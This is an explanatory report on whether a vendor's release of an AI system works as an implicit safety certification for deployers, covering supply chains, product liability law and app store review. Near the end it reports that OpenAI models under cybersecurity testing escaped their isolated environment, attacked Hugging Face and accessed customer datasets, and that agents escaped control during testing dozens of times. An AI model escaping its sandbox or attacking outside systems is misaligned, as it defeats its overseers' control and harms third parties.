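# Market availability as an implicit safety certification for deployed AI systems

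## What a vendor's release can and cannot tell a deployer

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) did not build it. A hospital, bank or city agency buys a finished product or pays for online access to a model, and the seller may have bought the main components from somebody else. A system's *release* is the vendor's decision to make it available to customers, whether to everyone or to a selected group. Many buyers, including hospitals, then do little safety testing of their own, perhaps because they take the release as a sign that the system is safe.

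*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits to show how several organisations can be involved in one product. One company trains a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose system for producing text. A second company fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on narrower data, in this case from two unrelated hospitals, and builds the app from the result. Suppose that the second company rents the model through a cloud provider's catalogue, and that a family clinic subscribes to the app. The company that trained the model is the *developer*. The cloud provider is a *platform*, a business that distributes other firms' systems. The clinic is the *deployer*, because it uses the system in its own work, and the app maker is the clinic's vendor. The patient, whose summary may list the wrong dose, has probably never heard of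 the firms behind the software.

The developer, the platform and the app maker each made a release decision, but only the app maker had clinics in mind.

Real supply chains are more tangled than this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search over more than 13,000 public documents and extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations. The result looks like a network in which a firm may supply another in one deal and buy from it in the next. The real network is presumably denser, because private contracts do not appear in public documents.

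*Explicit certification* means that a named body states that a product meets a stated standard for a stated use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act sets up certification schemes for self-driving vehicles and their operators, and provides for what is in effect a driving test for the vehicles. *Implicit certification* means treating the fact that a product is on sale as evidence that someone has found it safe, even though nobody has said so for the use in question. For example, a clinic manager may assume that no one would sell doctors a dangerous app, without knowing whether anyone checked it, against what standard, or for what use.

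### The case for trusting a release

The manager's reasoning has considerable merit, because the vendor knows far more about the product than the clinic does. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observe that organisations deploying AI services typically have no access to the underlying model, and often no information about how its developer trained and tested it. A clinic can examine little beyond the summaries the product produces.

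Vendors also risk losing money if their products cause harm or are used unethically. One of the 27 AI engineers interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) said his company had dropped a customer after the press reported that the customer was using the company's software unethically. He said the public's view of a firm's morals "has a direct impact on your bottom line". Where the law makes sellers pay for harm from defective products, vendors have another incentive to prevent it, although they commonly try to disclaim that responsibility by contract.

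Duplicating checks also costs money. Hopkins and colleagues treat the growth of supply chains as a healthy development, since specialised firms can do their part more cheaply. If a thousand clinics all checked whether the same model garbles drug names, each would pay for the same answer.

That last argument only covers properties that are the same at every clinic. To find out whether the app can handle this clinic's accents, specialties and record system, the clinic needs a *local evaluation*, a test that a deployer runs on its own data, users and tasks. The argument from reputation is also incomplete, because a failure damages a vendor's reputation only when people can trace it back to the vendor. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains with so little record-keeping that finding the point of failure is difficult, and each participant can plausibly blame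 another.

### How far a release should move the buyer's estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the clinic, before it learns whether the app is on sale, puts the chance that the app is safe for its own use at 70%. Suppose too that the vendor releases 95% of the systems that are safe for that use and 50% of those that are unsafe for it. Then:

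P(safe | released) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.815 ≈ 0.82

Of every 1,000 such apps, 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe. The vendor releases 665 of the safe ones and 150 of the unsafe ones, so 665 of the 815 apps on sale are safe. Release is therefore evidence of safety, lowering the chance that an app is unsafe from 30% to about 18%.

Now suppose that the vendor never tested the app for this use, so it releases 95% of the unsafe apps as well. There are then 285 unsafe apps and 665 safe ones on sale. The safe share is 665 out of 950, or 70%, the same as the clinic's starting estimate.

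How much a release tells the clinic depends on the ratio between the two release rates. Even after a year of testing by the vendor, the ratio for this clinic's use can be 1 if none of the tests would have caught the failures that matter there. In practice it will seldom be exactly 1, because a model that invents facts in general will also invent them in a clinic, and general tests catch some of that.

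The clinic usually does not know what the vendor tested. If it considers the test just described and no test equally likely, the release rate for unsafe systems averages 72.5%, and the estimate rises only to 75%. For the estimate to reach 95%, the vendor would have to stop about seven in eight unsafe systems. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how strict a vendor's checks must be before a buyer can rely on them.

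| What the clinic assumes about the vendor | Share of unsafe systems that the vendor releases | Chance that an app on sale is safe |
|---|---|---|
| It tested this use strictly | 12% | 95% |
| It tested this use loosely | 50% | 82% |
| It is equally likely to have tested loosely or not at all | 72.5% | 75% |
| It never tested this use | 95% | 70% |

The structure of AI supply chains gives us reason to expect many real cases to fall near the bottom of that table. Each participant has what Cobbe and colleagues call an *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which it cannot see who did what. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The developer therefore cannot foresee the many changing ways customers will use its model, and the clinic cannot see how the developer built it. A reliable risk assessment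 needs both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody in the chain has enough of both.

Reed and colleagues, writing three years later about AI agents, find much the same thing and give reasons why knowledge of risks does not reach the user. Firms keep it confidential, or they do not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when components from different firms interact. *Position is Power* (2025) shows the horizon in system prompts, the standing instructions that a firm places before the user's input. Several firms along a chain can each add their own, and each sees only what it added, even though the combination shapes the answer the user gets.

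Releases that are each sound on their own can also form an unsound product, because their components interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee telling a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an LLM writes its reply based on that classification. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress. Every component may have done what its vendor released it to do, and testing the LLM alone would have missed the problem.

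Releases also go out of date. Developers update their models regularly, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can break a downstream product or make it behave unexpectedly. If the app maker tested in March, its results apply to the March version of the model.

### What other buyers' choices add

The clinic manager might instead reason that if two hundred other clinics use the app, somebody must have checked it. Economists model this as an *information cascade*, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as a situation in which it is optimal for people to act without regard to their own private information.

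In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each receives a private signal that is right more often than not, and sees earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Ann follows her signal. If she adopts and Bob's signal is good, he adopts too; if his signal is bad, it cancels hers exactly and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's signal was good and that Bob's probably was, so she adopts even if her own signal is bad. Everyone after her faces the same decision and adopts whatever their own signals, so their choices add no information to what Ann's and Bob's revealed.

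If the signals are right 70% of the time, an onlooker who has seen two adoptions should put the chance that the product is good at about 75%, and that estimate should be the same after two hundred adoptions. When the product is bad, the first two people will both adopt it nearly one time in five.

Deployers may be worse off than Carol, who had a private signal even though she ignored it. If the two hundred clinics all bought the app because it was on sale, and none of them tested it, they would have bought it whether it was safe or not. The manager then learns nothing from their purchases beyond what the release already showed. The manager would learn more if some clinics had run local evaluations, or had used the app long enough to notice errors and report them. But evaluations cost money, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people have more reason to copy others when private signals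 are costly to acquire. They also find that cascades are fragile, so one clinic that published a bad test result might stop the rest.

### Many hands

If the app does list a wrong dose, it may be hard to say who should have caught it. Philosophers and lawyers call this the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility to any one of them. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies it to machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues argue that cloud services have since changed the problem, because the contributors are now often separate companies. Each company keeps control of its own component and rents it to the others, so typically no one controls the whole system.

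The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. One had built a machine-translation demonstration out of existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had written, and he did not think it was his job to correct biased output, because the next engineer would know about bias. He believed the final responsibility "lies at the client's side". Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer uses them to make gun barrels. A third had no time in his normal week to think about responsible AI, and nobody had asked him to.

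Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from parts whose inner workings other engineers can safely ignore. Their account is plausible, but the sample is small, includes only one woman, and predates the boom in LLM products. The interviews also concern people who build AI, so they provide little evidence about what buyers infer from a release.

For a larger study, *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 practitioners at 10 organisations that develop, deploy or use LLMs. They found that buyers trusted vendors to have built the system properly, while vendors trusted buyers to keep to the intended uses, add safeguards where needed and perhaps train their staff. One participant spoke of an inherent trust that a problem is "someone else's problem down the line".

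A check can be missed when each party relies on another to do it. The developer leaves clinical testing to whoever sells to clinics, the app maker assumes the developer has dealt with invented facts, and the clinic takes the release as proof that both have done their part. Each may be acting sensibly on what it can see. A court can still find a clinic or a vendor liable, whatever either believed about the other's tests.

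### What would count as evidence

Nobody has yet shown that deployers reason this way. Deploying a system without testing it is not proof, because there are too many other explanations. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), on early-warning systems that institutions buy to monitor students, reports that many public agencies lack technical expertise and see buying from a vendor as their only viable option. It also describes AI features that arrive inside existing software through subscriptions, donations or purchases too small to trigger a review. In those cases, perhaps nobody drew any inference at all. Other deployers may want to test but lack the money or access.

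Balayn and colleagues found organisations that would pay for an LLM service to keep up with competitors while knowing that it was not yet trustworthy. The full version of the study, *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), concludes that relationships in the supply chain sometimes rest on reliance rather than trust. Deployment without testing is therefore weak evidence that deployers treat availability as a safety certification, because it is about as likely if they don't, just as release without testing is weak evidence of safety because it is about as likely if the system is unsafe.

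The 2024 interviews also provide the closest thing to direct testimony. Some buyers trusted a vendor's LLMs because they had been satisfied with its conventional machine-learning products. One said, "We've built this trust, and therefore we're going to trust you". This resembles implicit certification, but these buyers relied on their relationship with the vendor and might have had less trust in a product offered on the same terms by a vendor they didn't know. The researchers recruited participants partly by convenience, and several of the researchers work for ServiceNow, a vendor of business software, so the interviews can show that some buyers reason this way but not how common it is.

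Better evidence would be a document from the time of the decision, such as a purchasing memo or meeting minutes, in which the deployer gives the product's availability as its reason for not testing. Interviews can also help. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) asked local government staff how they use the factsheets that vendors fill in about their own products, how long a proper assessment would take, and whether the factsheets speed up evaluation. Similar questions about availability alone would be directly relevant.

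An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. Researchers could give purchasing officers identical files on a product, tell half of them that it is on general sale and the other half that it is a limited preview, and compare how much testing each group asks for. Price and access would be the same for both groups, so neither could explain a difference. Researchers could also observe what deployers do when they learn that the vendor never tested their use. Those who had relied on the release would probably start testing or stop using the system, while those who had skipped testing to save money would be much less likely to change course. A deployer's statements after an accident deserve less weight than any of this evidence, because by then it has an obvious motive to say that it trusted the vendor.

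## United States product liability, from implied warranty to the Character.AI lawsuit

Legal history gives some support to a deployer that assumes a product on sale must be safe. American courts have long held that a merchant who sells a product makes an implied promise about its quality, even if neither party mentions quality. This promise determines who pays if the product is defective. It arises whether or not anyone has examined the product, so it is not evidence that anyone has.

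### A promise the seller never made

Under the old English rule of *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), a buyer who wanted a guarantee of quality had to ask for one. Judges relaxed this rule for goods that the buyer had no chance to inspect. In *Gardiner v. Gray* (1815), a buyer had ordered waste silk and received silk too poor to sell as waste silk. Lord Ellenborough held that the seller had to supply goods that could be sold under the contract's description, reasoning that nobody buys goods to throw them on a dunghill. Many American states wrote the principle into statute, first through the Uniform Sales Act of 1906 and later through the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law from 1952. Every state except Louisiana has enacted the Code's article on sales.

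Section 2-314 of the Code contains the *implied warranty of merchantability*, a promise implied by law in a merchant's sale that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty*, New York's enactment of the section, covers only sellers who are merchants in the kind of goods sold. It also requires the goods to pass without objection in the trade under the contract description.

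Fitness for an ordinary purpose is a modest standard. An app that summarises doctors' visits adequately at most clinics might meet it and still be dangerous at a clinic for newborns, where a misplaced decimal point in a dose can kill. Section 2-315 adds a promise that the goods suit the buyer's particular purpose, but only if the seller has reason to know of that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill. A clinic that subscribes through a website, without talking to anyone, would have trouble showing that the seller had reason to know either.

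Sellers can also disclaim the implied warranty of merchantability. New York's Section 2-316, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (New York State Senate), requires such a disclaimer to mention merchantability. California's version (FindLaw) also requires a written disclaimer to be conspicuous, and provides that phrases such as "as is" normally exclude all implied warranties. Software vendors routinely include a disclaimer, often in capital letters, so many deployers are relying on a warranty that their own contract excludes. Sellers of good and bad products use much the same wording, so buyers can learn almost nothing about safety from it.

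Testing can also reduce a buyer's rights. A buyer who examined the goods as fully as it wished before the sale has no implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. The same applies to a buyer who refused to examine the goods, but the Code's official commentary counts this as a refusal only if the seller demanded an examination. A clinic that ignored a free trial would therefore probably keep its warranty. If it ran a local evaluation and missed an obvious fault, however, it might lose its claim over that fault. The rule thus gives clinics an odd incentive not to test, though this is hardly a reason to skip the evaluation.

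All of this assumes that the Code applies, but its sales article governs goods. Courts have often applied it to packaged software, but less readily to software accessed online by subscription, which is how most deployers get their AI.

### Henningsen, Greenman and section 402A

A seller's implied warranty originally covered only its own buyer. *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) ended that restriction for cars in New Jersey. Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she heard a loud noise, the steering wheel spun in her hands, and the car hit a wall. She had signed nothing, and small print on the back of her husband's purchase order limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing defective parts within 90 days or 4,000 miles.

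The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the implied warranty protected Helen Henningsen against both the dealer and Chrysler, the manufacturer. It also struck down the disclaimer as contrary to public policy. The big American car makers all used the same form, so a buyer who disliked the terms could not get better ones elsewhere.

Three years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer liable without relying on a warranty. It applied *strict product liability*, under which a seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product without proof that the seller was careless. William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when a large piece of wood flew out of it and struck him on the forehead. His expert witnesses blamed inadequate set screws, which let normal vibration loosen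 the machine's grip. The manufacturer argued that Greenman had waited more than ten months to complain, too long for a warranty claim. The court upheld the jury's award of $65,000. Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable for injury from a defect in "an article he places on the market" if he knows that people will use it "without inspection for defects".

Traynor also found a representation "implicit in the machine's presence on the market" that the tool would do its intended work safely. This is close to a definition of implicit certification, but Traynor used the representation as a reason to make the manufacturer pay and did not treat the machine's presence on the market as evidence of safety. The Shopsmith had been on the market for years, and Greenman's was defective. Traynor held that liability should not depend on whether Greenman had believed the brochure, admired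 the machine's finish, or "merely assumed" that it would work safely. The aim was to put the cost of injuries on manufacturers instead of on people who could not protect themselves.

Justice Roger Traynor wrote in his concurrence in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, that consumers no longer had the means or skill to investigate products for themselves, and that years of advertising and trade marks had taught them to take products on faith. The idea that buyers treat a sale as a sign of safety was therefore already in American case law in 1944, as one judge's observation about mass markets. It applies better to a waitress handling a bottle than to a hospital whose information technology department may be able to investigate products itself.

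In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, generalised the rule in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that section a seller is liable for physical harm to a user, or to the user's property, on these conditions:

- The seller is in the business of selling such products.
- The product is in a defective condition that makes it unreasonably dangerous.
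- The product reaches the user without substantial change.

The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and never dealt with the user. The condition about substantial change may matter a good deal for AI, because a developer can point to any fine-tuning or instructions the app maker added.

According to the Institute's commentary, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The public's assumptions about safety are therefore part of the legal test. Under the Institute's later *Restatement (Third)*, from 1998, the test for most designs is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. States differ on which test they use, and Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

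Section 402A mainly helps people who suffer physical harm. A business that only loses money because its software does not work must usually rely on its contract. Traynor himself drew this distinction in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a case about a truck that bounced so badly that its owner could not run his haulage business properly. Deployers may therefore have less protection than the people their systems injure.

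How much reason liability gives a buyer to trust a release depends on the share of the harm that the vendor expects to pay for. Suppose that 30% of a vendor's apps are unsafe, that each app on sale earns $4 million, that each unsafe app causes $20 million of injuries, and that a $1 million test would identify the unsafe ones. If the vendor skips the test and pays a share *q* of the injuries, its expected return per app, in millions of dollars, is:

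4 − (0.30 × 20 × *q*) = 4 − 6*q*

If it tests and sells only the safe apps, it can expect (0.70 × 4) − 1 = 1.8. Testing is the better choice only if *q* is above about 0.37. These figures are invented and leave out reputation, but they show why a strict liability rule alone may not be enough. *q* is lower because some victims never learn that software was involved, while others cannot prove which component failed or settle for much less than they lost.

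### Sellers, suppliers and buyers who should know the risks

In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer, as well as the manufacturer, could be strictly liable for a defect. The court reasoned that retailers are part of the business of getting goods to the public, that they can pressure manufacturers, and that a retailer may be the only firm an injured person can reach. The dealer's disclaimer did not bar a claim for personal injury.

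Courts disagree about whether this reasoning extends to online marketplaces. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery through Amazon from a Hong Kong company. Some months later the battery exploded and burned her severely. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment, shipped the battery in its own packaging and restricted the seller's contact with the customer. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), another California court extended this holding to a hoverboard that the outside seller had shipped itself. But the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), because Amazon had never held title to the product. None of these cases settles whether a cloud platform that lists another company's model is liable for it.

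A company that builds a product from purchased parts is responsible for the finished product. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel had collapsed on a nearly new car. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not tested it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the supplier's reputation did not excuse Buick from doing simple tests before putting the car on the market. An app maker that relies on the reputation of a well-known model developer is in much the same position.

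The supplier of a part has more protection. In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), a federal appeals court held that DuPont was not liable for harmful jaw implants that Vitek, another company, had made with DuPont's Teflon. The material was sound for many uses, and DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for surgery and that Vitek would have to rely on its own medical judgement. The developer of a general-purpose model might make the same argument about a medical app built on it. The comparison is imperfect because a model's tendency to invent facts could count as a defect in the model itself.

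Suppliers can also point to what the buyer knows. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained air-conditioning technicians about a danger that people in their trade should already know. *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) dealt with a company that had supplied raw asbestos to Johns-Manville, a manufacturer with long experience of the material. The same court held that a supplier may leave it to such a buyer to warn later users, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to do so.

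The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed assumed that somebody further down the supply chain would deal with the problem. In California, a company can use such an assumption as a defence to a failure-to-warn claim only if it shows that it actually relied on a particular buyer and had good reason to do so. The defence does not apply to a claim that the product's design was defective.

Deployers mostly face a different kind of claim. Courts generally treat a hospital as providing a service, not as selling the devices it uses, so an injured patient usually has to prove that the hospital was careless. The hospital could reply that it did what other hospitals do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm that their crews would have avoided with working radios, and the tugs' owner argued that few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held that common practice was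 not a complete defense, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A clinic that doesn't test the AI it buys could therefore still be liable, even if few other clinics test theirs. Discrimination law has separate rules, which are at issue in the Workday lawsuit over hiring software.

### What official permission to sell proves

Some products need a government agency's permission before they can be sold. Two cases against Medtronic, a medical device maker, show that the legal effect of this permission depends on what the agency reviewed. Both were decided under a 1976 statute that bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for medical devices.

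Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after a wire in her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let Medtronic sell the wire because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market in 1976. The Supreme Court noted that such a review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The FDA had also told Medtronic not to read its decision as an endorsement of the wire's safety. The Court let the lawsuit go ahead because finding a device equivalent to an older one does not show that either is safe.

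*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter had gone through full approval, in which the FDA examines evidence of safety and effectiveness, weighs benefits against risks, and then forbids most design changes without its permission. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal law barred Riegel's claims because a jury would have been second-guessing a judgement the FDA had already made.

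The FDA weighed the catheter's risks before approving it, but even full approval did not establish that it was safe for every patient or use. Because of that approval, Riegel lost a claim he could otherwise have brought. Most AI medical devices in the United States came through the equivalence route, as Lohr's pacemaker wire did, so a hospital that cites FDA clearance for such a product should find out what the agency compared it with.

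### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, an app on which people talk with chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters, had been through neither kind of review. Sewell Setzer III used it for ten months before he died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleged strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence and deceptive trade practices.

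The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it continue (*Order*, 2025). A judge at this stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway made no findings about what the companies had done.

Strict liability requires a product, and the defendants argued that the app was a service. Section 402A gives only tangible examples, such as a car and a chair, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They rejected strict liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games, and they have disagreed about social media. Garcia had complained about sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She had also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, imitated human mannerisms,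 and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Conway distinguished the content of the conversations from the design of the app, and held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects like these. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

This distinction may be hard to maintain for a language model. Its designers choose how human it should sound, and that choice takes effect only through the words the model produces. If the case had gone to trial, the parties would probably have argued over how to classify the most damaging messages.

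For the negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the companies owed her son a duty of care. Conway found that they did, reasoning that by making the app public they had created "a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were able to control. Under this reasoning, the release obliges the vendor to deal with the risks, though a buyer may take it as a sign that the vendor has already done so.

The claims against Google concerned its role as a supplier. Under the rule Conway applied, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed intellectual property, and supplied specialised chips and cloud services without which there would have been no product. Conway accepted this as a sufficient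 claim, but noted that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology resembling what Google had made public. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the harm, which requires actual knowledge. Part of the support was that Google had refused in 2021 when Shazeer and De Freitas, who worked there on a conversational model called LaMDA, asked to release it. Google cited its policies on safety and fairness, and its employees had written about the dangers to users. The two men left that November and launched Character.AI within a year.

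A parent who found the app in 2023 could see that one company had released it, but not that another had decided against releasing something similar. Such unseen refusals make availability weaker evidence of safety when many firms can build similar systems, because the least cautious firm decides whether one reaches the public. If five firms could each release the same unsafe system, and each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would release it is about 67%.

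The app carried an age rating, which is something like a certificate. Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and over until the summer of 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and over. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had misrepresented the app to get the lower rating, which both convinced many parents that it was safe for children and let it past certain parental controls. After the change, according to the complaint, children under 17 posted one-star reviews because they could no longer use the app. That suggests the rating controlled access on some devices regardless of how parents understood it.

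There is less evidence about what parents believed. Another parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that when their son downloaded the app, the store presented it as fun and safe, with a 12+ rating. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents such families, describes a mother who believed that the chatbots were "rated safe for children as young as 12". Both accounts come from people in lawsuits, after the harm. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell's parents had never heard of language models and thought of such apps as a kind of game, which is closer to having no view of the risk than to trusting a certificate. Conway mentioned the rating only as background. She allowed the deceptive-practices claim because some characters insisted they were real people and others had labels such as "Therapist".

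Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The court dismissed the lawsuit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. No jury heard the case, so nobody determined whether the app was defective, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

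### The position at the end of 2026

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). That October, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) concluded that chatbots "are being treated as products, not speech". This is two journalists' description of a trend and does not bind courts, but it is consistent with Conway's order.

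VandeHei and Allen also expect company lawyers to press for less candour about the dangers of AI, because a plaintiff's lawyer can read a developer's warnings to a jury. Product liability often depends on what a company knew or could have foreseen, and AI developers have written about these dangers at length. The defence can argue, however, that open warnings show care. If the companies do publish less, deployers will have less information when they judge a release.

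Deployers may also face such claims. VandeHei and Allen expect substantial penalties for companies whose AI agents do damage, even if the company meant no harm. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies that use agents to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards. Documenting only that the vendor had released the product would be a weak defence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the harder case in which reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The victim might then recover nothing under negligence law, because nobody was careless.

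Proposals in Congress divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish certain technical documentation. As in the *Johnson* rule about trained technicians, the professional would be responsible for knowing the tool's limits. After the cyberattack described below, a bipartisan group of senators went further than either bill. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes their push for civil and criminal liability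 for both makers and users of advanced models.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in a case that did not depend on a product release. In July, models undergoing OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents attacked for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who joined 15 states in demanding answers, announced that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the harm came from OpenAI's own testing, not from anything it had supplied to a customer.

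Greenman's rule covers articles that a manufacturer places on the market, so it fits poorly with an attack by a system still under test. Bonta relied instead on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. He asked for the surrender of profits, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

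Xinhua reported that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators of over 80 occasions when agents had escaped its control during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. If so, a deployer that had read everything OpenAI published on the subject would have known of at most about a third of them.

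## App store review since 2008 and what users take it to mean

App stores give people better grounds for trusting a product than most sellers do, because Apple and Google check every app before listing it. Much of what outsiders know about Apple's check comes from a lawsuit by Epic Games over Apple's control of its App Store. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case without a jury and set out her findings in *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021).

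### From 452 apps to two million

The first iPhone, released in 2007, did not support third-party apps, and developers soon began breaking its restrictions to install their own. That October, Apple announced that it would allow them. In Epic v. Apple, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that the company wanted to keep the phone working as a phone and to keep malicious software out. When the App Store opened in 2008, its American version offered 452 third-party apps from 312 developers, few enough for Apple to choose them carefully. By the time of the 2021 trial, it held about two million, and "curation" meant only that an app complied with Apple's guidelines, which the company first published in 2010.

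Google's Android Market, which also opened in 2008 and later became Google Play, at first let developers publish without waiting for approval. Google disclosed in 2012 that it was scanning apps with an automated system called Bouncer, and in 2015 that its staff had begun reviewing apps before publication. Apple relied more on human reviewers, and Gonzalez Rogers found that it was slow to adopt automated tools. Both companies now use automated and human review.

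Android users can also install apps from other companies' stores. In *Literature review on security and privacy policies in apps and app stores*, written for the British government, Furnell (2021) found that some stores have clear review processes while others offer apps with known features that could put users' devices and data at risk.

### What a reviewer can check in twelve minutes

Apple's automated tools scan each submission, and then a person looks at it. According to Gonzalez Rogers, the reviewer confirms that the app matches its marketing description and that the permissions it requests make sense. A noughts-and-crosses game that requests access to health data may fail. Reviewers also look for fraud, copies of other apps and offensive content, which software detects poorly because so much depends on context. Nudity may be appropriate in a medical app, for example. Developers must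 also submit every update for review.

Apple had about 500 human reviewers at the time of the trial and said it completed 96% of reviews within 24 hours. It has reported about 100,000 submissions a week, which is 200 for each reviewer, or 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week without breaks. Many submissions are minor updates, so a new app probably gets more time.

Reviewers would miss some problems even if they had more time. Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple has limited ability to stop "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which change their behaviour after approval. Apple's contract forbids developers from hiding features from reviewers, but this doesn't stop a developer who is willing to break the contract.

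AI apps are harder to review because they often do little more than connect the user to a model running on a server. The developer can replace the model or loosen its filters without changing anything on the phone, so Apple receives no new file to review. The model can change without any dishonesty on the developer's part, for example when the developer rents it from a company that updates it.

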